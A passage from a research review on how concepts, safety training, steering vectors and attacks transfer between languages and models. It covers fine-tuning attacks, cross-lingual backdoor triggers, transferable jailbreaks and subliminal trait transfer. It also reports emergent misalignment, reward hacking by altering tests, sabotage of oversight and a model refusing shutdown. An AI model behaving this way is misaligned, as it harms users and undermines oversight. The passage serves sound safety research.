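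Other recent work also finds that a model's safety in a language depends on how that language connects to better-resourced ones. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that models were safer to begin with in languages that share more of their internal safety pathways with high-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the model's English representation of harm, though this evidence is correlational. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) finds that languages share safety features mostly in the middle layers, but safety signals are strongest in the late layers. A model could therefore have a shared concept of harm and still not use it fully in the late layers.

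In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built safety examples in 60 languages by translating templates and filling them with local people, places and things. Training on these examples made models safer outside English. In their tests, some models handled directly translated requests properly but failed on requests adapted to a local culture. So a model's concept of harm may be tied to the forms harm takes in English-language examples, as well as to the language itself.

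All the refusal rates above come from fairly small open models released in 2024, and they don't show how large the gap is in the leading models of 2026.

### Unwanted behavior spreads too

Harmful training in one language can undo safety training in others. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) reports that two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave more harmful answers in every language tested after being trained on harmful examples in only one. They could still answer ordinary questions in several languages, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the change. There is also evidence that hidden triggers planted in the training data for one or two languages work in others, and that more powerful models are more susceptible.

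These models learned to do openly harmful things, whereas in emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad example leads to bad behavior in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that models with this problem typically still refuse explicit harmful requests. In *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 3.35-billion-parameter model was trained on "insecure-text" data in English and then showed the problem in all eight languages tested, including Hausa, Urdu and Turkish. The effect was strongest in languages whose representations overlapped most with what appears to be a shared direction for misalignment. If so, the same overlap that helps good behavior spread between languages would also help bad behavior spread. The experiment covered only one model size, so it can't show whether the effect grows with scale.

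Harmless training can affect a model's safety differently in different languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples, separately in each of nine languages. They then tested the models on 440 harmful requests in both English and the training language. After training in Portuguese, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. But training this model in languages other than English generally made it answer fewer harmful requests in English. If safety depended on one shared feature that training turned up or down, the number of harmful requests answered should have moved in the same direction in both languages.

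### Model size or more languages?

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran the closest test of how model size affects this carryover, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They began with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to stop refusing. They retrained each one to refuse, using either 2,889 English examples or 2,889 examples in each of 12 European languages. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to harmful answers, averaged over six high-resource languages (including English) and six lower-resource ones, such as Slovenian and Latvian.

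| Training | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| Retrained in English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained in all 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Original Llama, for comparison | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

English-only training carried over strongly in both models, but less well in the larger one for lower-resource languages. In Slovenian, the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 20% of the requests, compared with 2% for the 8B model. We would expect the opposite if larger models always attached behavior to more general concepts.

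One possible explanation is that the larger model is better at telling languages apart and so learned a rule closer to "refuse harmful requests in English". Another is that the smaller model became more reluctant to answer anything. The test contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused too much would score well. The two starting models may also have differed in more than size, since Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't make them.

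Training in all 12 languages cut the larger 70B model's rate in lower-resource languages from 9.1% to 0.8%, but it didn't help the smaller model in those languages. The 12-language set was also 12 times as large, so the 70B model's improvement could come partly from having more examples.

The unmodified Llama models suggest the opposite about size, since the 70B model was much safer than the 8B model in lower-resource languages. But this comparison can't isolate transfer between languages, because the larger model may understand those languages better and the original safety training wasn't designed to use only English examples. Hawkins and colleagues also found that harmless training changed safety less in models with 3–4 billion parameters than in those with 0.6–1 billion. However, the larger models didn't follow the same pattern as the smaller ones, and the smallest model may just have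 deteriorated.

None of these studies varies model size alone. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same multilingual text, give each the same English-only safety training, and check for excessive refusals as well as harmful answers.

Size is easier to isolate in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To see whether one language helps another, they compared a model trained on a single language with one that split its training equally between that language and a second:

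transfer score = (2*d* − *t*) / *d*

Here *d* is the 42 billion tokens that the single-language model used, and *t* is the total that the two-language model needed to predict the first language equally well. If *t* is 84 billion, half of it in the first language, the second language did not help and the score is 0. If *t* is 63 billion, the score is 0.5.

In models with 2 billion parameters, the average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for those with different scripts. So a second language hurt more often than it helped, though closely related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other.

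Longpre and colleagues then varied the number of languages *K*, the number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens per language *D*. They summarized the results as

prediction error = *L* + *A* *K*^0.11 / *N*^*α* + *B* *K*^(−0.04) / *D*^*β*

where *L* is the error that remains however large the model and its dataset are, and *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are positive constants. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the second term by about 16%, because the languages compete for the model's capacity. It lowers the third by about 5%, because the languages help one another. To cover four times as many languages without doing worse on any of them, a developer would need a model about 1.4 times as large and about 2.7 times as much text in total, which is roughly a third less text per language.

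A larger *N* shrinks the second term, so adding languages hurts a larger model's performance less. But *N* doesn't appear in the third term, so the formula holds the help that languages give one another constant across model sizes. The smaller drop in performance therefore isn't evidence that larger models share more between languages, since a model with spare capacity could also use it to keep its languages separate.

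## Do probes, steering vectors and attacks work on other models?

Two models can have a high similarity score and still represent a particular concept differently, so transfer is a stricter test of whether their concepts match. Researchers find a direction for a concept such as truthfulness in one model, translate it into a second model's activations, and check whether it works the same way there. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which such a translation must exist, and these experiments test whether one exists in real networks.

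Directions for common concepts often work in a second model, even one from a different company, but usually less well than directions found in that model itself. In the most direct comparison, probes kept more of their performance after transfer than steering vectors did. Directions also transfer between small and large models, though there is little evidence that transfer improves as models grow.

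### How to carry a direction across

Two models' vectors usually differ in length, and their entries have nothing to do with one another, so a direction from model A means nothing in model B until someone translates it. Researchers run the same ordinary text through both models and fit a linear map *M* that predicts B's vector *b* from A's vector *a*. They then fit a second map *N* in the other direction:

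*b* ≈ *M* *a* + constant

*a* ≈ *N* *b* + constant

The text has no labels for the concept being studied, so a translated direction works only if both models represent the concept along directions that the map happens to match.

A steering vector *v* is a movement from one point to another. The constant shifts both points equally and cancels out, so the vector to use in B is *M* *v*. A probe *w* is a rule for scoring points. To score one of B's vectors with A's probe, we first translate the vector back into A's terms:

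*w* · (*N* *b*) = (*N*ᵀ *w*) · *b*

The probe to use in B is therefore *N*ᵀ *w*, where *N*ᵀ is the transpose of the reverse map (the matrix with its rows and columns swapped). The two rules differ for the same reason that lengths and prices change differently when a shop switches from meters to centimeters. A length of 2 meters becomes 200 centimeters, but a price of $5 per meter becomes $0.05 per centimeter.

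Suppose that each model's vectors have two entries, and that B's first entry is always twice A's while its second is half of A's. The steering vector (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 0.5) in B. A probe that adds A's two entries is also written (1, 1), but it becomes (0.5, 2) in B to give the same output.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector in A | (3, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Score from A's probe | 4 | 5 |
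| Vector in B | (6, 0.5) | (2, 2) |
| Score in B, probe carried correctly | 4 | 5 |
| Score in B, probe carried like a steering vector | 12.25 | 5 |

Using the wrong rule reverses the ranking of the two sentences. Both rules would give the same vector if B's space were only a rotated copy of A's, so the choice of rule matters only when one model stretches directions that the other doesn't.

### Small and large models of one family

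Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of three model families. On eight classification tasks, probes transferred from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 160-million-parameter one were on average about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model.

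Steering gave more uneven results. The team built vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in a given language, then moved them between its 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions. None of the 163 prompts asked for the language. The table shows the share of answers in the intended language for six of the 20 languages tested:

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
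|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Transfer tended to work better for languages that are common in web text. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on overwhelmingly English web text, which contains little information about how either model represents Greek. Failed transfers are generally harder to interpret than successful ones. Here, both models have a Greek vector that works well, so the 4% may reflect a poor map rather than a difference between the models.

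Researchers normally judge a transferred vector against the second model's own, but the French row shows that this comparison can be misleading. The 9B model's own French vector barely worked, while the imported one worked. A model's own vector is just one estimate of the concept's direction, and it can be a bad one.

Chen and colleagues also found that features for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. They suggest that a larger model may use most of its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. If so, a small model may have no direction for some of a large model's more specific concepts.

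A direction for a simple behavior can still transfer across a much larger jump in model size. *VERS* (2026) took a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters that makes its reasoning shorter and less hesitant. A linear map carried this direction into larger Qwen3 models, where it had the same effect at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, though the researchers tuned its strength for each model. A tool that describes the small model's activity in words, and then rebuilds the activity from that description, worked less well on larger models. It recovered 63% of the variation in the small model but only 33–39% in models with 8 and 30 billion parameters.

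Steering vectors may transfer without a map when two models start from the same weights, though further training can change what the vectors do. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors that make a model better at mathematics, then inserted them unchanged into sibling models that had received different further training. The results ranged from 0.94 to −0.34, on a scale where 1 is the improvement from the sibling's own vectors. The lowest result came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned to follow instructions, which got worse at mathematics with vectors from its mathematics-tuned sibling.

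### Models from different companies

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the two kinds of transfer directly. They fitted maps between Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) on 12,800 neutral texts.

Within each model, the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best direction for steering toward it. A good probe gives less weight to directions in which examples vary a lot for unrelated reasons. The best steering directions were closer to the difference between the average activations for examples with and without the concept. The researchers therefore used separate rules to transfer a good probe and the difference in averages between models. They compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

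The table gives each transferred direction's performance as a share of what the receiving model's own direction achieved. For probes, the share counts only performance above chance.

| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
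| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept more of their effectiveness than steering vectors did in 11 of the 12 cases, and also for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question. But Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. By that standard, nine of the 12 cases are inconclusive, mostly because the steering result fell between 50% and 80%. Of the other three, two showed strong sharing for both probes and steering vectors, and one showed strong sharing for probes but weak sharing for steering vectors.

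Part of the gap comes from how the study scores probes. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random example of the concept above a random non-example, and the models' own probes already scored 96–98%. Near that ceiling, a probe can lose much of its power to separate the two groups while its score hardly falls. On a scale without the ceiling, the transferred probes kept 65–79% of that power, and they beat steering in nine of the 12 cases instead of 11. The maps also fit the texts about truthfulness and sentiment much worse than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors. All 12 cases involve the same three models, so they are far from independent.

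Still, the pattern is plausible, and it would matter for safety. It suggests that models are more similar in how they recognize a concept than in how they use it, and a goal depends on how the concept is used. A lie detector built for one model might then work on another more reliably than a method for making the model honest. Steering toward truthfulness also transferred less well than steering toward positive sentiment in all six rows of the table, by 8 to 29 points, and truthfulness is closer to what developers want from an AI.

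Some of the transfer would not have been visible from geometric similarity alone. The sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma were no more similar to Gemma's own sentiment vector than vectors built from shuffled labels were, but they had 70–72% of its effect. Gemma's own vector seems to consist largely of components unrelated to sentiment.

### A rotation between models

Steering transferred much more completely in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026). For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text. They then looked for a rotation that turns one model's word directions into another's. A rotation keeps all angles and lengths, so it can succeed only if both models arrange the words in much the same shape.

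They fitted rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others, using 17 language models from five families. In the late layers, a transferred vector made its word the model's top choice among 2,500 candidates about 97–99.5% of the time. It also had similar effects on other words to the model's own vector. For example, pushing a model toward "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". Across thousands of other words, the two vectors' effects correlated at 0.72. The best unrestricted linear map did only slightly better, at 0.78.

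These results look stronger than Sadeghi and Becker's, probably because the task is easier. Making "elephant" more likely requires two models to represent one word similarly, whereas making answers more truthful requires them to represent truthfulness similarly across every subject.

A rotation's success is somewhat surprising, because theory guarantees only that a linear map relates the representations of models with identical predictions, and a linear map can also stretch the space. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that a rotation is enough because the world gives models the same relations among concepts to learn, and models that learn them would arrange the concepts in the same shape. They haven't tested this, and learning the relations from similar text would also produce the same shape.

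They also moved directions between language models and 19 image classifiers that had never received text. Transfer worked both ways in all 437 pairings, but the transferred vectors had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own. Two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers' scores went to closely related classes, so a push toward one breed of dog would also raise the scores of other breeds. This fits the earlier finding that text and image models match on broad categories far more than on fine distinctions.

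The agreement also depended on how a model was trained. Image models trained without labels, such as DINOv2, showed no such agreement in these directions once the researchers added a simple classifier, even though their ordinary representations resembled those of other models. So two models can represent images similarly but use those representations differently.

### Translation without matched examples

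All of these maps require running the same inputs through both models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement for text-embedding models, which turn a whole document into one vector for use in search. Its method learns to translate one model's vectors into another's, using vectors that the two models produced from different documents.

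This can work if the two clouds of vectors have the same asymmetrical shape. An unlabeled map of Europe fits over a labeled one in only one way, because the coastline isn't symmetrical. Researchers had already used the same idea to match the words of two languages without a dictionary.

The translated vectors closely resembled those the second model would have produced, even when the two models had different designs and training data. They also revealed sensitive information about the original documents, so a leaked database of vectors is a privacy risk. The translation's success is strong evidence of shared structure, because the method had no matched examples to show which vectors go together. But embedding models learn from similar text, so the structure could still come from their data.

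### Traits that pass through meaningless data

Subliminal learning, a kind of transfer that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, mostly fails between different models. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for some animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the animal. A "student" model trained on the numbers acquired the same preference.

Their explanation is that the teacher and student began with the same weights. Training the teacher to like owls moved its parameters in a direction that also slightly changed the numbers it writes. When an identical student learns to imitate those numbers, the easiest adjustment moves its parameters in much the same direction, so it comes to like owls too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used a Qwen2.5 teacher with 7 billion parameters that favored cats. The share of answers naming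 cats rose from 2% to 68% in an identical student, but changed by only −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points in students of four other sizes from the same family.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) slightly overstates the case in concluding that identical starting weights are necessary for subliminal learning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia models for most comparisons. They counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

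| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
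| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect remains after every change, but at a small fraction of its strength. Shared starting weights aren't always the main factor. Transfer between OLMo models with the same starting weights was no stronger than between those with the same training text.

The link between owls and certain numbers seems to be mostly specific to one set of weights. Two models can both have a good concept of an owl and still differ in what else changes when they come to prefer owls. Ordinary prose is different because any model that can read it has access to its meaning. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through text filtered in the same way.

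The main risk for developers comes from training a new model on the outputs of a closely related one, which is common practice. The new model may acquire an unwanted trait even if developers remove every visible mention of it from those outputs.

### Inputs that fool more than one model

An adversarial input is one altered to make a model fail. Image researchers noticed early on that an input designed to fool one classifier often fools others, which is puzzling if different models make unrelated mistakes.

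*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between models. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the right label. Separately trained classifiers learn many of the same patterns from the data, so an input that exploits them will fool several models at once. To show that the patterns carry real information, the researchers trained a classifier on images whose labels looked wrong to people but matched the patterns. It then classified ordinary photographs well.

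If this is right, such attacks transfer because the models have learned the same features, but not the ones people use or the trainers intended.

Attacks on language models transfer less predictably. Prompts that Zou and colleagues (2023) developed against open models got harmful answers from Google's PaLM 2 in up to 66% of cases, but from Anthropic's Claude 2 in only about 2%. Both are general-purpose models trained on broadly similar text, so the gap probably comes more from differences in safety training than in concepts.

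Similar representations do seem to help attacks transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, compared 20 open models and found that attacks transferred more often between models that represented harmless prompts alike. They also trained some models to imitate another's harmless answers, which made the models' representations more similar, and attacks then transferred more often. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, which could arise because models from the same family share the same weak safety training. But imitating another model's answers can change more than a model's representations, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the cause.

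### What is known about scale

None of this work shows that directions transfer better between two large models than between two small ones. Murphy and Brostow come closest to testing this. They grouped their language models into four sizes, from about 1 to 13 billion parameters, and transfer succeeded at least 97% of the time in every group. That left so little room for improvement that the test could hardly have revealed a trend. The similarity of the models' word directions stopped rising at about 1 billion parameters when measured by CKA, but continued to rise when measured by the neighbor score.

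Their harder tests show no benefit from a larger receiving model. Using vectors from language models to change which object a model reported seeing in a photograph worked 84% of the time in the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 77% of the time in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions. In the study by Sinii and colleagues, vectors exchanged between related Qwen models gave on average 42% of the full improvement in the 1.5-billion-parameter models and 28% in the 7-billion-parameter ones. Both differences are small and could easily be due to the particular models rather than their size.

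A better test would transfer a difficult concept, such as truthfulness, between two small models and then between two large ones from the same families, fitting every map on the same text. It would also have to check that the maps were equally accurate at both sizes. Larger models have longer vectors, so a map between them has many more numbers to estimate, and a less accurate map could hide a real increase in shared concepts.

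## Does training attach to broader concepts in larger models?

A model can have a broad concept and still learn a narrow rule, so abstract features matter for its goals only if training makes use of them. It often does. For example, fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialized dataset, can teach a model one narrow bad habit and also make it act maliciously on unrelated subjects, which is hard to explain unless the training strengthened a broad concept.

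The evidence that training attaches to broader concepts in larger models is mixed. Influence functions, an early method of tracing a model's answers to its training data, suggested that larger models generalize more abstractly. In later experiments, bad habits spread most consistently in models with more than 200 billion parameters, but size had no clear effect among smaller models. When a category was new to the models, the larger ones generalized less. Model family and training data seem to matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

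### Tracing an answer back to its training examples

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if its training data included one more copy of a given passage. Retraining the model for every passage would cost far too much, so Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approximated the effect from the finished model:

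influence = *g*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(passage)

Here *g* is the change in parameters that would most quickly make a text more likely, and *H* describes how sharply the training error rises as the parameters move. Learning the passage shifts the parameters, mostly in directions that raise the error on the rest of the data only slightly, and the formula measures how much that shift makes the answer more likely. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

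The team applied this to four research models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. One test used an answer in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down because it enjoyed living and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared strings of words with the answer but had little to do with its subject, such as one about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

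A word problem about selling clips gave a similar result. The smallest model drew on a legal dispute over clips in an elevator, while the largest drew on a passage that worked out an average number of friends. The difference was smaller for simple factual questions, since even the smallest model often drew on passages containing the relevant fact.

Grosse and colleagues also took the ten English passages with the most influence on each of two English conversations, then translated the conversations into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size.

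These results are suggestive, but they rest on a modest number of examples that the researchers judged by reading. An assistant larger than any of the four models wrote many of the answers. The smallest model might never have produced such answers itself, so shared words may have been the only connection it could make. The study also covers only pretraining, and developers instill most of an assistant's intended behavior later.

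The method itself may also be unreliable. It approximates a tiny change to a finished model, so it would miss any larger reorganization during training. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that it performed poorly in most of the settings tested.

### How a broad rule can be the cheaper one

A toy calculation shows why a larger stock of concepts could change what a model learns. Suppose that developers train a model on examples of insecure code, and that two rules fit them. The narrow rule is "write insecure code" and the broad one is "harm the user". As in the furniture shop example, each extra bit in a rule's description halves its weight before training. All the numbers are invented:

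| | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Odds before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that must build the broad concept | 30 bits | 40 bits | 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, for the narrow rule |
| Model that already has the broad concept | 30 bits | 10 bits | 2²⁰, or about 1 million to 1, for the broad rule |

The examples fit both rules equally well, so adding more wouldn't change the odds. The reversal comes entirely from what the model had already learned.

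It also depends on the narrow rule still needing 30 bits. A model that already knows a lot about security flaws might need only 8 bits for it, and the narrow rule would then be favored 4 to 1.

### From insecure code to general malice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a case of a model learning a broad rule instead of a narrow one, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model's responses to prompts unrelated to programming included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

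Most of the model's answers were still normal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterward for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with the eight questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned. The rate was 0.2% for a model trained on secure code, so learning to write code wasn't the cause.

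In a more informative control, Betley and colleagues trained another model on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and found no emergent misalignment. The code was still insecure, but writing it no longer implied bad intent. The main model therefore seems to have learned something about the intent behind the code as well as its flaws. Malice is an abstract proxy here, like the furniture shop's over-broad rule.

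Bad advice has a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and mathematics. Every dataset of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers in the same areas did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

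Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect by training open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared even when they trained only a rank-1 adapter, an add-on that can push a layer's activity in just one direction. But these datasets don't always produce the effect in small models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on one of the datasets mixed with ordinary chat. Only one became clearly misaligned outside the subject of its dataset, in 18% of answers. The paper attributes the suppression of the effect in the other five to the chat data.

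Even harmless-looking data can produce emergent misalignment. In later work, Betley and colleagues trained models on facts that were individually harmless but together implied a particular persona, such as Hitler. Woodruff trained models on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models probably learned what sort of character would give such answers. They can't simply have extended a harmful act to new subjects, because nothing in these examples harms anyone.

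### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for the concept that the training had strengthened. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's internal activity, and compared how active the features were before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment.

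The most powerful one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made their answers less malicious. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined.

GPT-4o probably had this concept before the fine-tuning, as in the second row of the toy calculation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned.

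*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. This can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues got similar results with a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. But a loss of good behavior may contribute. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active during the harmful training, and that reactivating them can realign the model. However, many of the features that worked best had only a limited ability to misalign the original model when turned down.

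Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenge the idea that every harmful dataset strengthens the same persona. They measured how far 822 test questions lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's representations. Questions closer to the data got more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Data written as requests for advice also caused about twice as much misalignment, on average, as the same content written as code.

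They also compared the average change in activity that each dataset caused. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the changes from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The changes from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

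This is good evidence against a single switch for malice. But the average change reflects everything that fine-tuning altered, including answer format, so two models could share a persona feature and still change in different directions overall. In Qwen2.5, the changes from fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on unpopular tastes had a similarity of 0.80, which could reflect a shared concept of a bad or contrary character, or just a shared chat format.

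How broadly a trained behavior spreads therefore seems to be a matter of degree, with the behavior spreading most readily to situations the model already represents as similar. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found a related pattern for four behaviors in two models. A behavior learned under a fixed instruction spread less widely when that instruction moved the model further from its default persona.

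### Is the broad rule really easier to learn?

Soligo and colleagues argue that a model learns general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The researchers tried several learning schedules to keep the misalignment within the training task, but found no strong case of a model that fit the training data as well while behaving better elsewhere.

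Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer and no example to copy. Rewarding bad advice still made it broadly misaligned. A score carries very little information, so they suggest that the broad behavior is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

However, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the narrow task first. They saved copies during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. By then, the models had learned an average of 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. A model that had simply learned to harm the user should have become more misaligned while it was learning to write insecure code.

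The early copies may still have learned more than a narrow rule. Each test used only 720 answers, so it could have missed a small shift toward malice that later grew. The timing also depends on the subject. In models trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared when they had learned only 39% of the task, though some test questions were themselves about human safety. A model may well learn a mixture of rules, with the broad one gaining influence as training continues. If so, stopping early would limit how far misalignment spreads, as it did in most of Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments on code.

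### Reward hacking and what the task implies

Nobody would deliberately train a commercial assistant to write insecure code, but reward hacking arises in ordinary training. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by altering the tests that are meant to check its code. Wang and colleagues found that a model that hacked real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

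In a 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that learning to reward hack led to broader misalignment, an effect called emergent misalignment. The reward hacking took place in the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses for its products. Later chat training removed the misalignment in some contexts but not in others.

Anthropic also changed what the model learned by saying in the training instructions that hacking was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked, but hacking no longer implied that it was the sort of assistant that breaks rules. Anthropic has since used the technique to train its commercial models. In a separate study by Tan and colleagues, which Schreiber and Goldstein cite, inoculation cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to 3%.

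Part of that improvement may be an illusion. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training instructions, even if it has the opposite meaning. Similarly, GPT-4.1 seemed fine after training on the educational version of the insecure-code data, but misbehaved when the test questions included cues from the training prompts.

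Mixing in good examples also hides the problem. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and ordinary chat made up the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers told it to write its answers inside a Python template. Another GPT-4o model learned from recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

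The toy calculation can account for this by adding a third rule, "harm the user, but only when writing code". If the concept of harm takes 10 bits and the condition another 8, the rule takes 18 bits and starts out 256 to 1 behind the unconditional one. Insecure code fits both rules, but an ordinary helpful chat fits only the conditional one. With the same assumed error rate of 1% in the examples, two such chats put the conditional rule ahead by about 38 to 1.

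A concept can therefore be broad in what it makes a model do but narrow in when it applies. The fish model was trained only to poison recipes, yet it also gave bad answers about fishing trips and maritime business. Someone who tested it only with ordinary questions would miss this and conclude that it had learned nothing broad.

### Comparing models of different sizes

Schreiber and Goldstein compared the widest range of model sizes. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Another AI model scored their answers from 0 to 10. The gap in scores between the two versions of each model had a correlation of 0.67 with model size. Only two of the open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, were significantly misaligned in both training runs.

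Some of the models differ mainly in size, while others are the same size but had different training. The table gives the gap for these, averaged over the two runs:

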